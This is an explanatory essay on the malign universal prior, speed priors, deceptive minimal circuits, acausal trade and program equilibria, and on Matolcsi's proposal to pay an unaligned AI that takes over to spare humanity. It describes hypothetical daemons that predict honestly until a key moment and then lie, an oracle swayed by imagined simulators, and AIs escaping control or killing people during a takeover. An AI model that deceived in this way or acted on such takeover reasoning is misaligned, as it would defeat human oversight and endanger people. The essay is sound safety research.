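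This rule doesn't exclude the original mugging. Sandberg and Manheim generously allow evidence to shift the odds by a factor as large as the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, roughly 10 to the power of 4 × 10¹²². If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe, its prior probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹, which evidence within that limit could easily overcome. If the AI also applies Hanson's penalty, the rule does exclude the story, but the AI would then keep refusing the mugger even after the sky opened.

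They have a stronger case against universes whose value our actions cannot change. This objection doesn't apply to Dai's proposal if escape is possible, or if simulators respond to what we do. Even then, the lack of evidence would make it hard for a bounded agent to know how to act. For any simulator who would reward an action, the agent can imagine another who would punish it, and comparing their exact weights under the universal prior is uncomputable.

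In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky says he would refuse the mugger in an ordinary alley, but if the sky really opened, he would ask whether his prior had been wrong instead of mechanically updating it. He concedes that this is logically incoherent but defends it as a consequence of limited computing power. An agent that cannot work out everything its assumptions imply may discover that it misjudged a probability. He would want an AI to do the same but admits he has not fully specified how.

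## Hostile reasoners inside the universal prior

An agent that predicts with the universal prior considers universes with enormous computing power even if no mugger mentions them. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that some short programs contain intelligent beings who would deliberately corrupt the agent's predictions. If he is right, the agent is unsafe to use for important decisions, even though nobody gave it a harmful goal.

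### Christiano's argument

Suppose people connect an AI to a camera, and the AI uses the universal prior to predict what the camera will record next. The intended program simulates our universe and reads off the camera's data. It has to contain the laws of physics, the universe's starting state, and directions for finding one camera on one planet and turning its signals into bits. The directions are probably long, even if the laws are short.

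A rival program runs a different, simpler universe in which life evolves. The inhabitants work out that their universe is a short program, so its output counts in the universal prior. They simulate other universes, find people who use the prior for important decisions, and make their own universe output what the camera records. Their program gains weight as less accurate programs drop out. When a decision matters to the inhabitants, they change the output to whatever will make the people act as they want.

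The argument, which Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains in more detail, has five premises:

1. The universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones.
2. Some short programs run universes in which intelligent life evolves.
3. Some of the inhabitants have a reason to influence people who use the prior, and enough computing power to do it.
4. They can work out which predictions matter and how to control their universe's output.
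5. For those predictions, their program has more weight than the honest one.

Xu guesses that describing such a universe would take only 10 to 1,000 bytes. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules take about 6 bytes in the most compact language, a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square takes 8, and instructions for which cell to read and how often take 2. The people's observations contain perhaps a megabyte, including which version of the prior they use and that their decision is important. A program that reproduces those observations would be about a million bytes long, and the description of the hostile universe would be at most a thousandth of that. The 8 bytes are the weakest part of this estimate, because nobody has shown that so small a pattern ever leads to intelligent life.

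Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and later starts to lie need not be longer than one that stays honest. Nobody has to write the change into the program, because its inhabitants decide to make it, and their decisions follow from the physics the program already contains.

They also don't need to predict everything well. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours theirs, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the rest, the inhabitants gain the equivalent of 30 to 40 bits. The loss is small if only some civilisations would try this. If a civilisation adopts the plan with a probability of 1 in 1,000, that reduces the gain by about 10 bits.

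### Predictoria and Adversaria

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, uses the name Predictoria for the universe where people use the prior and Adversaria for the one whose inhabitants try to mislead them. He used to reject the argument because he reasoned that if an ideal predictor thinks it may be in a simulation, it is probably right, and nobody has tricked it. Conversations at a conference partly changed his mind.

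He quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both universes have the same physics and differ only in how they began.

| Part of the program | Real Predictoria | Predictoria simulated in Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | The shared laws | The same laws |
| Starting conditions | Predictoria's | Adversaria's |
| Pointer | Where the planet is | Where the simulation is |

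The two programs should be about equally long. Adversaria's technology and intentions add no length, because they develop by themselves as the program runs.

But Adversaria can run many simulations. Suppose each universe has 10²² places to read data from, and pointing to any one takes 73 bits. If Predictoria has one real planet and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of it, the simulations together have a trillion times as much weight as the real planet, an advantage of 40 bits. Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations must count for a trillion times as much as one. For instance, if one simulation is much easier to point to than the others, the others add very little.

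Dai concludes that people in Predictoria should constantly expect departures from normal physics. If nothing unusual happens, that should be evidence against their being in a simulation. But Adversaria can stop each simulation soon after intervening and reuse its computing power for a new one that matches everything Predictoria has observed since.

Wyeth answers that the program must also specify when the intervention happens. Fewer than 2²⁰ moments can have a description shorter than 20 bits, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at most about 3% of those seconds could have one. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth accepts that this could take many years, and that fear of Adversaria might influence important decisions in the meantime.

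Adversaria may also need a shorter pointer to the data. The honest program needs bits to pick out a camera on an inhabited planet, because under the universal prior the data could just as well come from the middle of a star or a cloud of dust. Adversaria simulates only decision-makers, which narrows the choice without any extra bits. It has this advantage because the prior's hypotheses, like AIXI's, leave out the predictor itself, so the honest program, unlike Adversaria's plans, doesn't explain why the data should come from something that makes predictions.

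### Whether the attackers could control the output

In a response to Christiano, Michael Cohen argues that Adversaria's inhabitants would not know how to send a message. In the standard model, a program's universe exists on the computer's work tapes. Separate instructions determine what the computer writes on an output tape, and the output tape never affects the work tapes. The inhabitants therefore can't observe which part of their world produces the output. For every computer that writes 1 at some moment, an equally likely one writes 0.

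Cohen gives an example with 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That makes 3⁸⁰ (about 1.5 × 10³⁸) equally likely possibilities, and no amount of intelligence would help the inhabitants choose between them.

Christiano replies that the honest program has the same problem, because very few sets of output instructions would read from an ordinary camera on Earth. The inhabitants can look for simpler places that a program might read from and send their message through many of them at once. They could control the highest-energy events in their universe, arrange matter in star-sized clumps, or build a quadrillion cameras. Their message only has to be easier to read than the output of one camera that nobody designed to be read this way.

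Cohen also doubts that the inhabitants would want to interfere. If someone is running their universe to make predictions, its output must already match that person's data. Changing the output could lead the person to discard the program, so most inhabitants would want to leave it alone. Christiano answers that a civilisation could attempt the plan with a probability of 1%, a penalty of only about 7 bits. Cohen objects that rational agents don't settle such questions at random. He thinks Christiano keeps replacing sensible behaviour with luck, a few bits at a time, until the inhabitants' intelligence explains very little of what they do.

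Christiano agrees that the outcome depends on how many bits each program needs. Nobody can calculate those numbers, so his claim that the hostile programs would probably dominate is a judgement. The weaker claim, that they have some influence on the prior, is much easier to accept.

### Whether anyone would use the prior

In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that Adversaria could not simulate anyone who uses the universal prior, because the prior is uncomputable and Adversaria is a computer program. Its inhabitants could find only people who use some computable substitute, and a practical substitute would favour programs that answer quickly. Adversaria would have little weight in such a substitute because it has to run through the history of whole galaxies before it answers anything. Its inhabitants could therefore influence the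 universal prior, which nobody uses, but not its practical substitutes.

Even if the substitute includes Adversaria among its programs, Adversaria's inhabitants would have to simulate a universe that is simulating them to see what the predictor will do. Their simulation always runs slower than their own world, so by the time it reaches the moment they want to influence, that moment is in their past.

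A commenter answers that the hostile reasoners may not need a complete simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can learn how to manipulate it without simulating it. The commenter grants that a predictor making the best possible use of its computing power would be safe, because no program inside it could predict better than the alternatives. But the predictors that people build are not that efficient.

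Wyeth lists several other obstacles:

- Adversaria must have simple physics, and intelligent life must evolve there by itself. If the program had to describe intelligence directly, the honest program could use the same description to find the camera.
- Life must evolve fairly soon, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and have plenty of computing power to spare.
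- They may have to coordinate with other civilisations that are attempting the same thing.
- Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and someone there must be able to work out what Adversaria wants.

He sees no obvious flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior is probably harmless in practice. Any robot would have to approximate the prior, and the argument may or may not apply to the approximation.

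The need to coordinate may be the least serious of these obstacles. Xu suggests that 100 civilisations with different goals could each interfere with a probability of 1% and still expect a hundredth of the gains. He also describes a defence in which people use very precise historical data to choose their version of the prior, so that attackers would have to simulate that history exactly to know which version to target. Attackers without the computing power to do this would lose the 20 to 30 bits that they gain from favourable versions.

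### Limiting the running time

The simplest response is to make slow programs less likely. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, starts from the idea that whatever computes our universe has limited resources. His *speed prior* requires that all the data no program can compute within t steps have a total probability of at most a constant divided by t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a close relative:

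S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, and ℓ(p) is its length. Doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 100-bit program that takes a trillion steps therefore has about the same weight as a 130-bit program that takes a thousand. Schmidhuber's version is similar, but counts each bit of length twice.

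Xu thinks that such a prior might help, because Adversaria's inhabitants need a very long time to evolve, understand their physics and simulate other worlds. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. A program that runs for 10¹²⁰ steps loses 399 bits, or about 50 bytes, which is far less than Xu's megabyte. A hostile program 1,000 bits shorter than the honest one would still have more weight, even if it took 10¹²⁰ times as many steps.

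The speed prior also makes some odd predictions about our world. Schmidhuber infers that the universe has at most about one chance in a thousand of lasting a thousand times longer than it already has. He also infers that large quantum computers will not work well, because they would take too much computation to simulate.

Filan and colleagues prove that when the data come from an efficient program, both versions predict well, with the number of mistakes growing only with the logarithm of the amount of data. But no efficient method can calculate either prior for all data, for much the same reason that no program can compute AIXI's choices. If an efficient method existed, an efficient program could use it to always output whichever bit was less likely under the prior, and the prior would make far more mistakes than the proof allows. Filan and colleagues' method for Schmidhuber's version takes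 roughly 2²ⁿ steps for n bits of data in the worst case. For 200 bits, that is more than the 10¹²⁰ operations available in the observable universe so far.

A strict limit on running time excludes more. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, a commenter recommends *time-limited induction*, which considers only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain number of steps. The usual guarantee still holds for programs within these limits. The predictor's total error exceeds that of any such program by at most about the number of bits needed to describe the program.

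Suppose the limit is 10³⁰ steps. A program that runs a universe of 10¹²⁰ operations exceeds it by a factor of 10⁹⁰, so the limit excludes any Adversaria as large as our universe. But it also excludes our own physics, because by Lloyd's estimate a direct simulation of our universe's history takes at least 10¹²⁰ operations. The only programs left to compete are approximations of the world, such as weather models and statistical rules.

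Another commenter considers this a serious loss, because the predictor's hypotheses no longer correspond to scientific theories. The predictor would succeed only by searching until it found some efficient learning program, which might have purposes of its own. The defender of time limits replies that most science outside particle physics also consists of approximations.

Physical limits restrict this predictor too. At 10³⁰ steps per program, the universe's 10¹²⁰ operations would be enough to try every program of up to 299 bits, or about 37 bytes. Xu's Game of Life universe takes only 16 bytes, so only the limit of 10³⁰ steps could exclude it. That depends on how quickly a civilisation can evolve. If each cell took one operation per step, a universe with 10¹⁵ cells could run for 10¹⁵ steps within the limit. Nobody knows whether such a small universe could produce a civilisation, which would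 also have to simulate its victims within the same 10³⁰ operations.

### What a time limit leaves in

A limit on computation that rules out simulating a universe can still allow simulating a mind. Bostrom's estimates for the brain imply that 10³⁰ operations could simulate one person thinking for between 300,000 and 300 million years. A program that described a reasoner directly, instead of simulating its evolution, could easily fit within the limit if the description were short enough. The reasoner could consider in the abstract which kinds of civilisation are likely to exist and what they would want, without simulating them.

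The guarantee about errors does not exclude such a program, because the program can predict honestly almost all the time. If the best honest program takes 1,000 bits to describe, the guarantee permits about 1,000 bits of error in total. Assigning only a 1 in 1,000 chance to what actually happens uses about 10 of those bits. The guarantee therefore allows up to about 100 such mistakes, and one at the right moment might be enough for a hostile program.

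Christiano calls a program like this a *daemon*. It has its own goals and predicts well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. Deceptive alignment is the same idea applied to a trained model. In *Open question* (2018), he attributes daemons in the universal prior to "too much compute" and asks whether they would disappear if people selected only for efficiency. Specifically, he asks whether the smallest circuit (a network of logic gates without loops) that solves a problem can be a daemon.

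Christiano suspects that the smallest circuit that predicts well can't contain a daemon. A daemon uses some of its gates to work out whether it should predict well. During testing the answer is always yes, so a smaller circuit could leave out those gates and just predict. This is hard to prove, partly because nobody has defined a daemon precisely. A daemon's calculations might also be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit.

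*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that the smallest circuit that solves a task could still behave deceptively. Given a large set of tasks, each of which is to classify images according to a fresh set of examples, the smallest circuit for the whole set may be one that trains a model on the examples and then runs it. Selecting for a small circuit keeps the training procedure simple, but doesn't guarantee that the trained model is simple or honest. If training produces a deceptive model for even one task, the circuit behaves deceptively on that task. Hubinger then shows how to combine all the tasks into a single task with the same smallest circuit.

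One commenter asks why the smallest circuit would train anything when it could store good rules for each task. Hubinger answers that the stored rules take up more space with every added task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. Another commenter points out that the proof would work for any property a circuit might have, not just deception. This commenter thinks the proof shows that two open questions are equivalent without answering either. Hubinger's result therefore removes a hoped-for guarantee of safety, but doesn't show that small circuits are usually dangerous.

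The question has some bearing on current AI because developers also find predictors by searching. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) interprets language models as limited versions of the ideal predictor. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) lists several other recent attempts to explain deep learning with the theory, although it argues that no prior is truly universal. A language model does too little computation to simulate a universe in which reasoners evolve. If it performed 10¹⁵ operations per word, it could simulate a human brain for only 0.01 to 10 seconds before each word. But a learned predictor with goals could be far smaller than such a simulation.

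### The same attack without the universal prior

Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, argues that the universal prior contributes little to the danger. He imagines that humanity is in a dispute with neighbouring aliens and consults a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity asks how likely its president is to approve of the outcome ten years later if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it gives in.

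By any ordinary calculation, war is more likely to satisfy the president. But the oracle reasons that briefly simulating an oracle at a moment like this takes very little computing, so there may be millions of simulations for every real case. It thinks whoever runs them probably hopes to influence real oracles, and it estimates that more civilisations share the aliens' values than humanity's. It concludes that the simulators would probably show it a satisfied president if it favoured giving in, so it predicts that giving in will win more approval.

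The oracle suspects that it is in a simulation and tries to guess what the simulators want, as in anthropic capture. It does this without weighing programs by length or running other universes.

Matolcsi finds two mistakes in how people used the oracle. First, the oracle's evidence differs from the evidence people have. A farmer who loses his home to the aliens could argue that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an oracle, so he is probably real. The oracle would agree that this is good reasoning for the farmer, but would doubt that he exists.

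The larger mistake was to ask the oracle for a probability instead of an expected value, so its answer left out how much the decision matters in each case. Suppose the odds are a million to one in favor of the world being a simulation, but the decision affects a billion times as much if the world is real. The real case then matters about a thousand times as much in expectation, so people should act as if the world is real.

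The universal prior is needed only if the universe is infinite. There would then be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so the oracle couldn't simply count them. The prior weights each one by how many bits it takes to describe. An attacker could run a single simulation in a place with a short description, instead of millions. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same. He doesn't expect either to matter in the near future, because there are more ordinary reasons not to rely on an oracle.

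If he is right, a time limit on hypotheses is not enough to protect a predictor that can reason about simulators. Vanessa Kosoy reaches a similar conclusion in a review posted under Xu's essay. She thinks the attack needs only an AI that prefers simple explanations, forms hypotheses about its own observations rather than about a world that contains it, and can work out what distant civilisations would do. By her account, predictors that use speed priors and neural networks could also be vulnerable.

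Another commenter finds this reasoning too strange to act on, and says no theory about other universes would persuade him to stab his family. He suggests building AI that stops and asks people whenever a plan seems good in one way and terrible in another. Kosoy replies that an AI that stopped at every small conflict of this kind would never do anything. If it tolerated some conflict, it could still favour the simulation hypothesis, because that hypothesis would explain so much that the honest one doesn't. She thinks a reliable defence probably requires hypotheses that include the AI as part of the world.

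## Acausal trade between bounded agents

A distant civilisation that could corrupt an AI's predictions might offer it a trade instead. *Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate or affect each other, based on each predicting the other. *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-joking April Fools' Day essay, gives an example with two superintelligences in separate universes. One aims to protect all sentient beings and the other aims to make paperclips. The paperclip-maker spares a small civilisation in its universe, and in return the protector turns an uninhabited star in its own universe into paperclips, though neither ever sees what the other has done.

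In ordinary trade, a buyer can inspect the goods, sue the seller or refuse to deal again. An acausal trader has only its prediction.

Cooperation between near-copies takes less work. Two copies of a program facing the same choice will choose alike, so each can treat its own decision as evidence of the other's without modelling the other. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* extends this idea to distant agents whose decisions are merely correlated. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) distinguishes this kind of cooperation from acausal trade. In Stuart Armstrong's earlier toy model of acausal trade, the agents want different things and are unsure whether the others exist.

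Blackmail relies on similar predictions, but the victim would be better off if the blackmailer had never thought about them, whereas both sides of a trade expect to do better than if they had no dealings.

### What each side has to know

An acausal trader needs good reason to believe four things about its partner:

1. The partner exists.
2. It wants something the trader can provide.
3. It makes decisions in a way the trader can predict.
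4. Its choice depends on what the trader chooses.

In acausal trade, an agent has no reason to help its partner unless the partner's help depends on whether the agent helps. If the partner would help anyway or would never help, the agent gains nothing by helping.

Doubts about these four beliefs compound. Suppose an agent can give up one unit of value and will get three back if all four are true. If it is 80% sure of each, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%, and it expects 1.23 units back. If it is 70% sure of each, the chance falls to 24%, and it should refuse because it expects only 0.72 units back. Its partners make the same calculation, and if they expect few others to take part, they will contribute less too.

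### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have a simple model in which the first three beliefs are certain. In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Suppose the game is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

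Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation can be a program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. But an extra space in one program would make both defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considers this equilibrium too fragile to be likely in practice.

Looser checks of an opponent's code are easy to fool. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament where many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. Programs written by AI can do better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) finds that language models write programs that analyse the opponent's code and adapt their strategy to it.

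### Why full mutual simulation fails

An agent could instead simulate its partner to see what the partner does. *The Hour I First Believed* describes a thought experiment in which two people sit in separate rooms, each with a supercomputer that perfectly simulates the other's brain. They negotiate with the simulations, and each cooperates after seeing that the other will.

This omits the supercomputers we use to simulate each other. If my partner's choice depends on what her computer shows her, my simulation of her must include that computer, which is simulating me. An exact simulation needs more memory than the machine it copies, and our two machines cannot each have more than the other. Even with unlimited memory, two programs that each run the other and copy its answer would keep calling each other forever.

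### Simulation that stops at random

Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, until one of them cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain copies that answer, so both players always cooperate.

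The average number of nested calls is (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.05, this is 19 calls, or 20 levels including the original program. Only about 0.6% of chains have more than 100 levels. Each simulated opponent makes its own random choices, so the simulation samples the program's behavior rather than copying the opponent's actual run. The programs therefore avoid the memory problem, although an unusually long chain could still exhaust a real computer's memory.

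The opponent has little reason to defect. With ε at 0.05, a player who always defects gets 3 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, averaging 1.1, while cooperating earns 2.

Filan objects that the programs keep repeating the same exchange, and that this takes longer the smaller ε is. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the answer.

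The method breaks down with three players if each program simulates both of the others. With ε at 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the twentieth level would contain about 376,000 simulations. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) provides a formula that puts the chance of the process ever finishing at only about 5%. Simulating one opponent at random works in some games, but not if the program has to work out who defected first so that it can punish the right player.

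Cooper and colleagues fix this with a shared list of random numbers. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It simulates every player in those rounds by giving each one the list with the beginning removed. The simulated programs run simulations of their own, but most of these are duplicates. If the programs store their results, three players with ε at 0.05 need only about 57 different simulations on average.

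With the shared list of random numbers, these programs can sustain any average result that gives every player more than the worst the others could force on them, but without it they cannot always do so. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get ten each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The other two can prevent this if both hire lawyers, which gives everyone nine, but one lawyer is useless against a defector. Without the shared numbers, the two pirates may not detect the defection at the same time, and Cooper and colleagues prove that no program of this kind can sustain full cooperation in this game.

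Agents that have never been in contact have no obvious source of shared random numbers. This lack may matter less for acausal trade than for pirates. Cooper and colleagues show that the full range of results returns when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. Each agent acts only in its own universe, so payoffs take this form if the agents value what happens in each universe separately.

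### Proofs of limited length

A program can also reason about its opponent without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The original version could search proofs of any length, so no computer could run it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits FairBot to proofs of up to k characters.

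Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k, the limit on proof length, is large enough. This is hard to see because each program appears to need proof that the other will cooperate first, so it looks as if both will run out of proofs to check and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them either got it wrong or gave an invalid argument.

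The reason is a version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem applies to a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P. Such a system can always prove P itself. Here P is the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. Anyone reading their code can see that if P has a proof of at most k characters, the programs will find it and make P true. Critch shows that a proof within the limit exists:

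1. He constructs a sentence S that means "if S has a short proof, the programs cooperate".
2. Suppose S does have a short proof. A slightly longer proof can then confirm that the short one exists. Together they prove that the programs cooperate, still within k characters.
3. The programs would find this combined proof and cooperate. So if S has a short proof, the programs cooperate.
4. That is exactly what S means, so the first three steps have proved S.
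5. This proof of S is itself short, because its length hardly depends on k. Even if k is 10¹⁰⁰, writing k takes only about 330 binary digits. S therefore has a short proof, and the programs cooperate.

Two different programs can cooperate in the same way, even if they are written in different languages. They need to search longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) explains that some proof-based programs also cooperate with Oesterheld's simulating program.

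Limiting the length of proofs makes FairBot computable, but trying every proof is still infeasible, because the search would exhaust the universe's computing capacity at proofs of 49 characters. A real program would need to be given the outline of Critch's argument or have another way to find it. Cooper and colleagues warn that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

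FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would score higher by defecting. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes PrudentBot, which avoids this by also checking that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against an unconditional cooperator.

| Method | Result between two agents | Main difficulty |
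|---|---|---|
| Full mutual simulation | Fails | Neither machine can contain the other and itself |
| Simulation that stops with probability ε | Cooperation after 20 levels on average if ε is 0.05 | The agents must be able to run each other's code |
| Proofs of up to k characters | Cooperation if k is large enough | Finding the proof, especially about a neural network |

Critch imagines two FairBots in separate rooms that print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, yet one program cannot print "defect" while the other prints "cooperate". Acausal trade relies on the same logic, but someone first had to give each FairBot the other's code. An AI on Earth has no copy of the code of a superintelligence in another universe, and it could not get one through better simulation or better proofs.

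### Norms instead of bargains

The strong version of acausal trade in *The Hour I First Believed* relies on enormous computing power. Superintelligences work out what the simplest universes contain at every moment, discover who lives there, and agree to merge all their values into one. This pact amounts to a moral law that covers every universe. Directly simulating even one universe like ours would take all the computation available in it, so no agent in our universe could do this.

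Critch has since proposed a less demanding picture, which he calls acausal normalcy. He argues that distant civilisations would rarely simulate one another, because written arguments take less computation and don't lead to endless simulations within simulations. Each would work out which norms nearly all civilisations could agree on and follow those, rather than look for individual trading partners. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as not entering someone's territory without consent. Very different minds can easily recognise a boundary like a skin, a fence or a national border, so each can expect others to think of the same norm.

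This replaces detailed knowledge of one partner with general knowledge of many, which seems much more realistic for a bounded agent but makes the conclusions vaguer. One critic asks why civilisations would settle on norms instead of merging their values, and notes that many members of this society might be AIs that escaped their makers' control. Critch answers that merging also requires rules about boundaries, because an agent could exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share.

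Others reply that some simulation may still be worthwhile. Arguments probably bring diminishing returns, so an agent might use simulations to check a few details. It could also reuse earlier results for the inner levels of a nested simulation rather than rerun them. Simulation can also influence agents that follow causal decision theory, which would ignore a distant partner but might care whether they are in a simulation themselves.

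Critch doesn't expect any of this to make AI safe. People break such norms all the time, and he doubts that an AI would automatically discover and obey them.

### Paying an AI to spare its makers

Some possible partners are easier to predict than aliens. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes one such partner, a civilisation much like ours that succeeded in building safe AI. It uses a small part of its resources to simulate other societies that are about to build advanced AI, and observes what happens when an AI takes over.

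To earn a reward, the simulated AI has to leave people alive and free on Earth. It must also change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm those people. It has to do this before it becomes smart enough to test whether it is in a simulation. If it complies, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, they stop it, but may let it keep running on a server.

As in Nelson's AI deterrence, a real AI cannot tell whether it is one of the simulated ones. Suppose it values every planet equally and assigns probability p to being simulated. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet in the real case and gains ten in the simulated case, so it gains on average when 10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 (about 9%). An AI that mainly wants to survive would have even more reason to comply.

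Matolcsi regards this as acausal trade. Civilisations that succeed give up planets, and in return AIs elsewhere spare people whom those civilisations will never meet. He accepts that this is a bad deal for someone who cares only about total happiness, because the civilisations give up ten planets to save one. He would still make the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

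Nate Soares of MIRI objects that the civilisations that succeed may be too rare to offer enough in trade. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and each branch has a weight equal to its probability. Suppose humanity would have needed 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds, to succeed. The successful branches then have a combined weight of 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about 1 in 3.8 × 10²².

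*A Map of the Universe* estimates that signals sent from Earth will reach only about 2 × 10²¹ stars. If the survivors offered all of them, the offer would be worth about a twentieth of a star to an AI that values matter in proportion to its amount. This confirms Soares's remark that the survivors would struggle to buy even one star for the losers.

But Matolcsi asks for a planet. If the average star is as heavy as the Sun, a twentieth of a star has the mass of about 18,000 Earths. On mass alone, the survivors could therefore make the deal by offering 1/18,000 of everything they could reach.

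The AI could lose far more from delay. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of waiting puts one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of range. That is about 4 × 10¹¹ stars. If alien civilisations are also expanding, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million.

The deal is worthwhile for the AI if the fraction of resources on offer, divided by 2ⁿ, is greater than the fraction it loses by sparing Earth, where n is the number of even-odds coincidences humanity would have needed. The table gives the largest n for which this is true. Matolcsi thinks people could easily agree to give one part in ten million.

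| What sparing Earth costs the AI | Survivors offer everything | Survivors offer one part in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| The planet's mass | 89 | 65 |
| A year's delay, at one part in 5 billion | 32 | 8 |
| A year's delay, at one part in 100 million | 26 | 3 |

With 75 coincidences, the deal works only if survivors give up the larger amount and the AI loses only the planet. If humanity's chance is one in eight, or three coincidences, the smaller amount is just enough to make up for even the largest loss from a year of delay.

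### Which civilisations count

Matolcsi doesn't believe humanity's chances are anywhere near as low as 1 in 2⁷⁵. He also thinks Soares is measuring the wrong chance. The simulators could come from any civilisation similar enough to think of the same proposal, including one that diverged from ours 200 years ago, not just from a branch that split off recently. Such civilisations might often succeed even if our own failure is now almost certain.

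Soares also argues that the survivors would not know which AI had killed their counterparts or what it wanted. One branch might produce an AI that wants paperclips, and another an AI that wants giant gold obelisks. If there are 2ᴺ plausible AIs and the survivors can't tell which are real, they have to divide what they offer among all of them, so each AI gets very little.

In Matolcsi's version, the simulators can observe what the simulated AI wants and reward it accordingly. He adds that a young AI is as ignorant as the simulators. Suppose half of all civilisations succeed, and each of these runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should think the chance that it is simulated is two-thirds. It will later learn many arbitrary facts, such as its planet's gravity and its creator's name. If it can't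 tell which facts are more typical of real worlds, it has no reason to change this estimate.

Soares replies that an AI should favour the simplest explanation of its world, and that the laws of physics pick out real histories far more precisely than simulators can. The two kept arguing and eventually discussed betting $100 on the verdict of independent judges.

How much the AI can compute seems crucial. An AI that could calculate which histories physics is likely to produce might notice that a simulated one was unusual, but a young AI with limited computing power could not do that calculation. This favours Matolcsi's side and explains why he wants the AI to commit early. The simulators in his proposal could also let life evolve on real planets, and the resulting history would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary one.

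He lists several other ways the plan could fail. The AI may dismiss the idea that it is in a simulation. It may think of so many possible simulators with different wishes that it ignores them all. It might also kill billions of people while taking over, because speed matters more to it than losing part of its reward. Its goals might be so horrible that no decent civilisation would give it ten planets.

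### Commitment races

Knowing how a partner thinks doesn't settle how to divide the gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, one player could submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if the other player submits a matching program that always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. If the other player accepts, the first gets 2.4 points on average and the second gets 1.2. That is unfair, but the second player would get only 1 point if both defected, so a player who expects this program should give in to it.

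Each side thus has a reason to fix its demands before it learns what the other has demanded, which creates a *commitment race*. If both commit to the larger share, their programs don't match and both defect. Between agents that never communicate, one can gain an advantage without committing earlier in time, if it fixes its policy without considering the other's and the other then predicts that policy and adapts to it. This rewards an agent for thinking less before it makes a permanent decision.

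A bounded agent is particularly at risk because it may commit before it has worked out the consequences. Programs like Oesterheld's are safer because they fix only how the agent responds, and the agent can still cooperate with a partner it did not foresee. But responding this way requires access to the partner's behaviour, which distant agents lack.

Matolcsi's proposal requires the AI to commit itself permanently before it can check whether the simulators exist. An AI that would do this for simulators who want people to live might also do it for simulators who want something else. As with blackmail by simulation, the AI most at risk seems to be one that can follow the argument but judges it poorly.

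Physical limits reduce this danger in one respect, because an AI on Earth cannot learn enough about any particular distant civilisation to negotiate with it. But acting on a guess or rewriting a goal takes very little computation. While people still control an AI, they can forbid it to make permanent commitments based on such guesses, but Matolcsi's offer is meant for an AI they no longer control.
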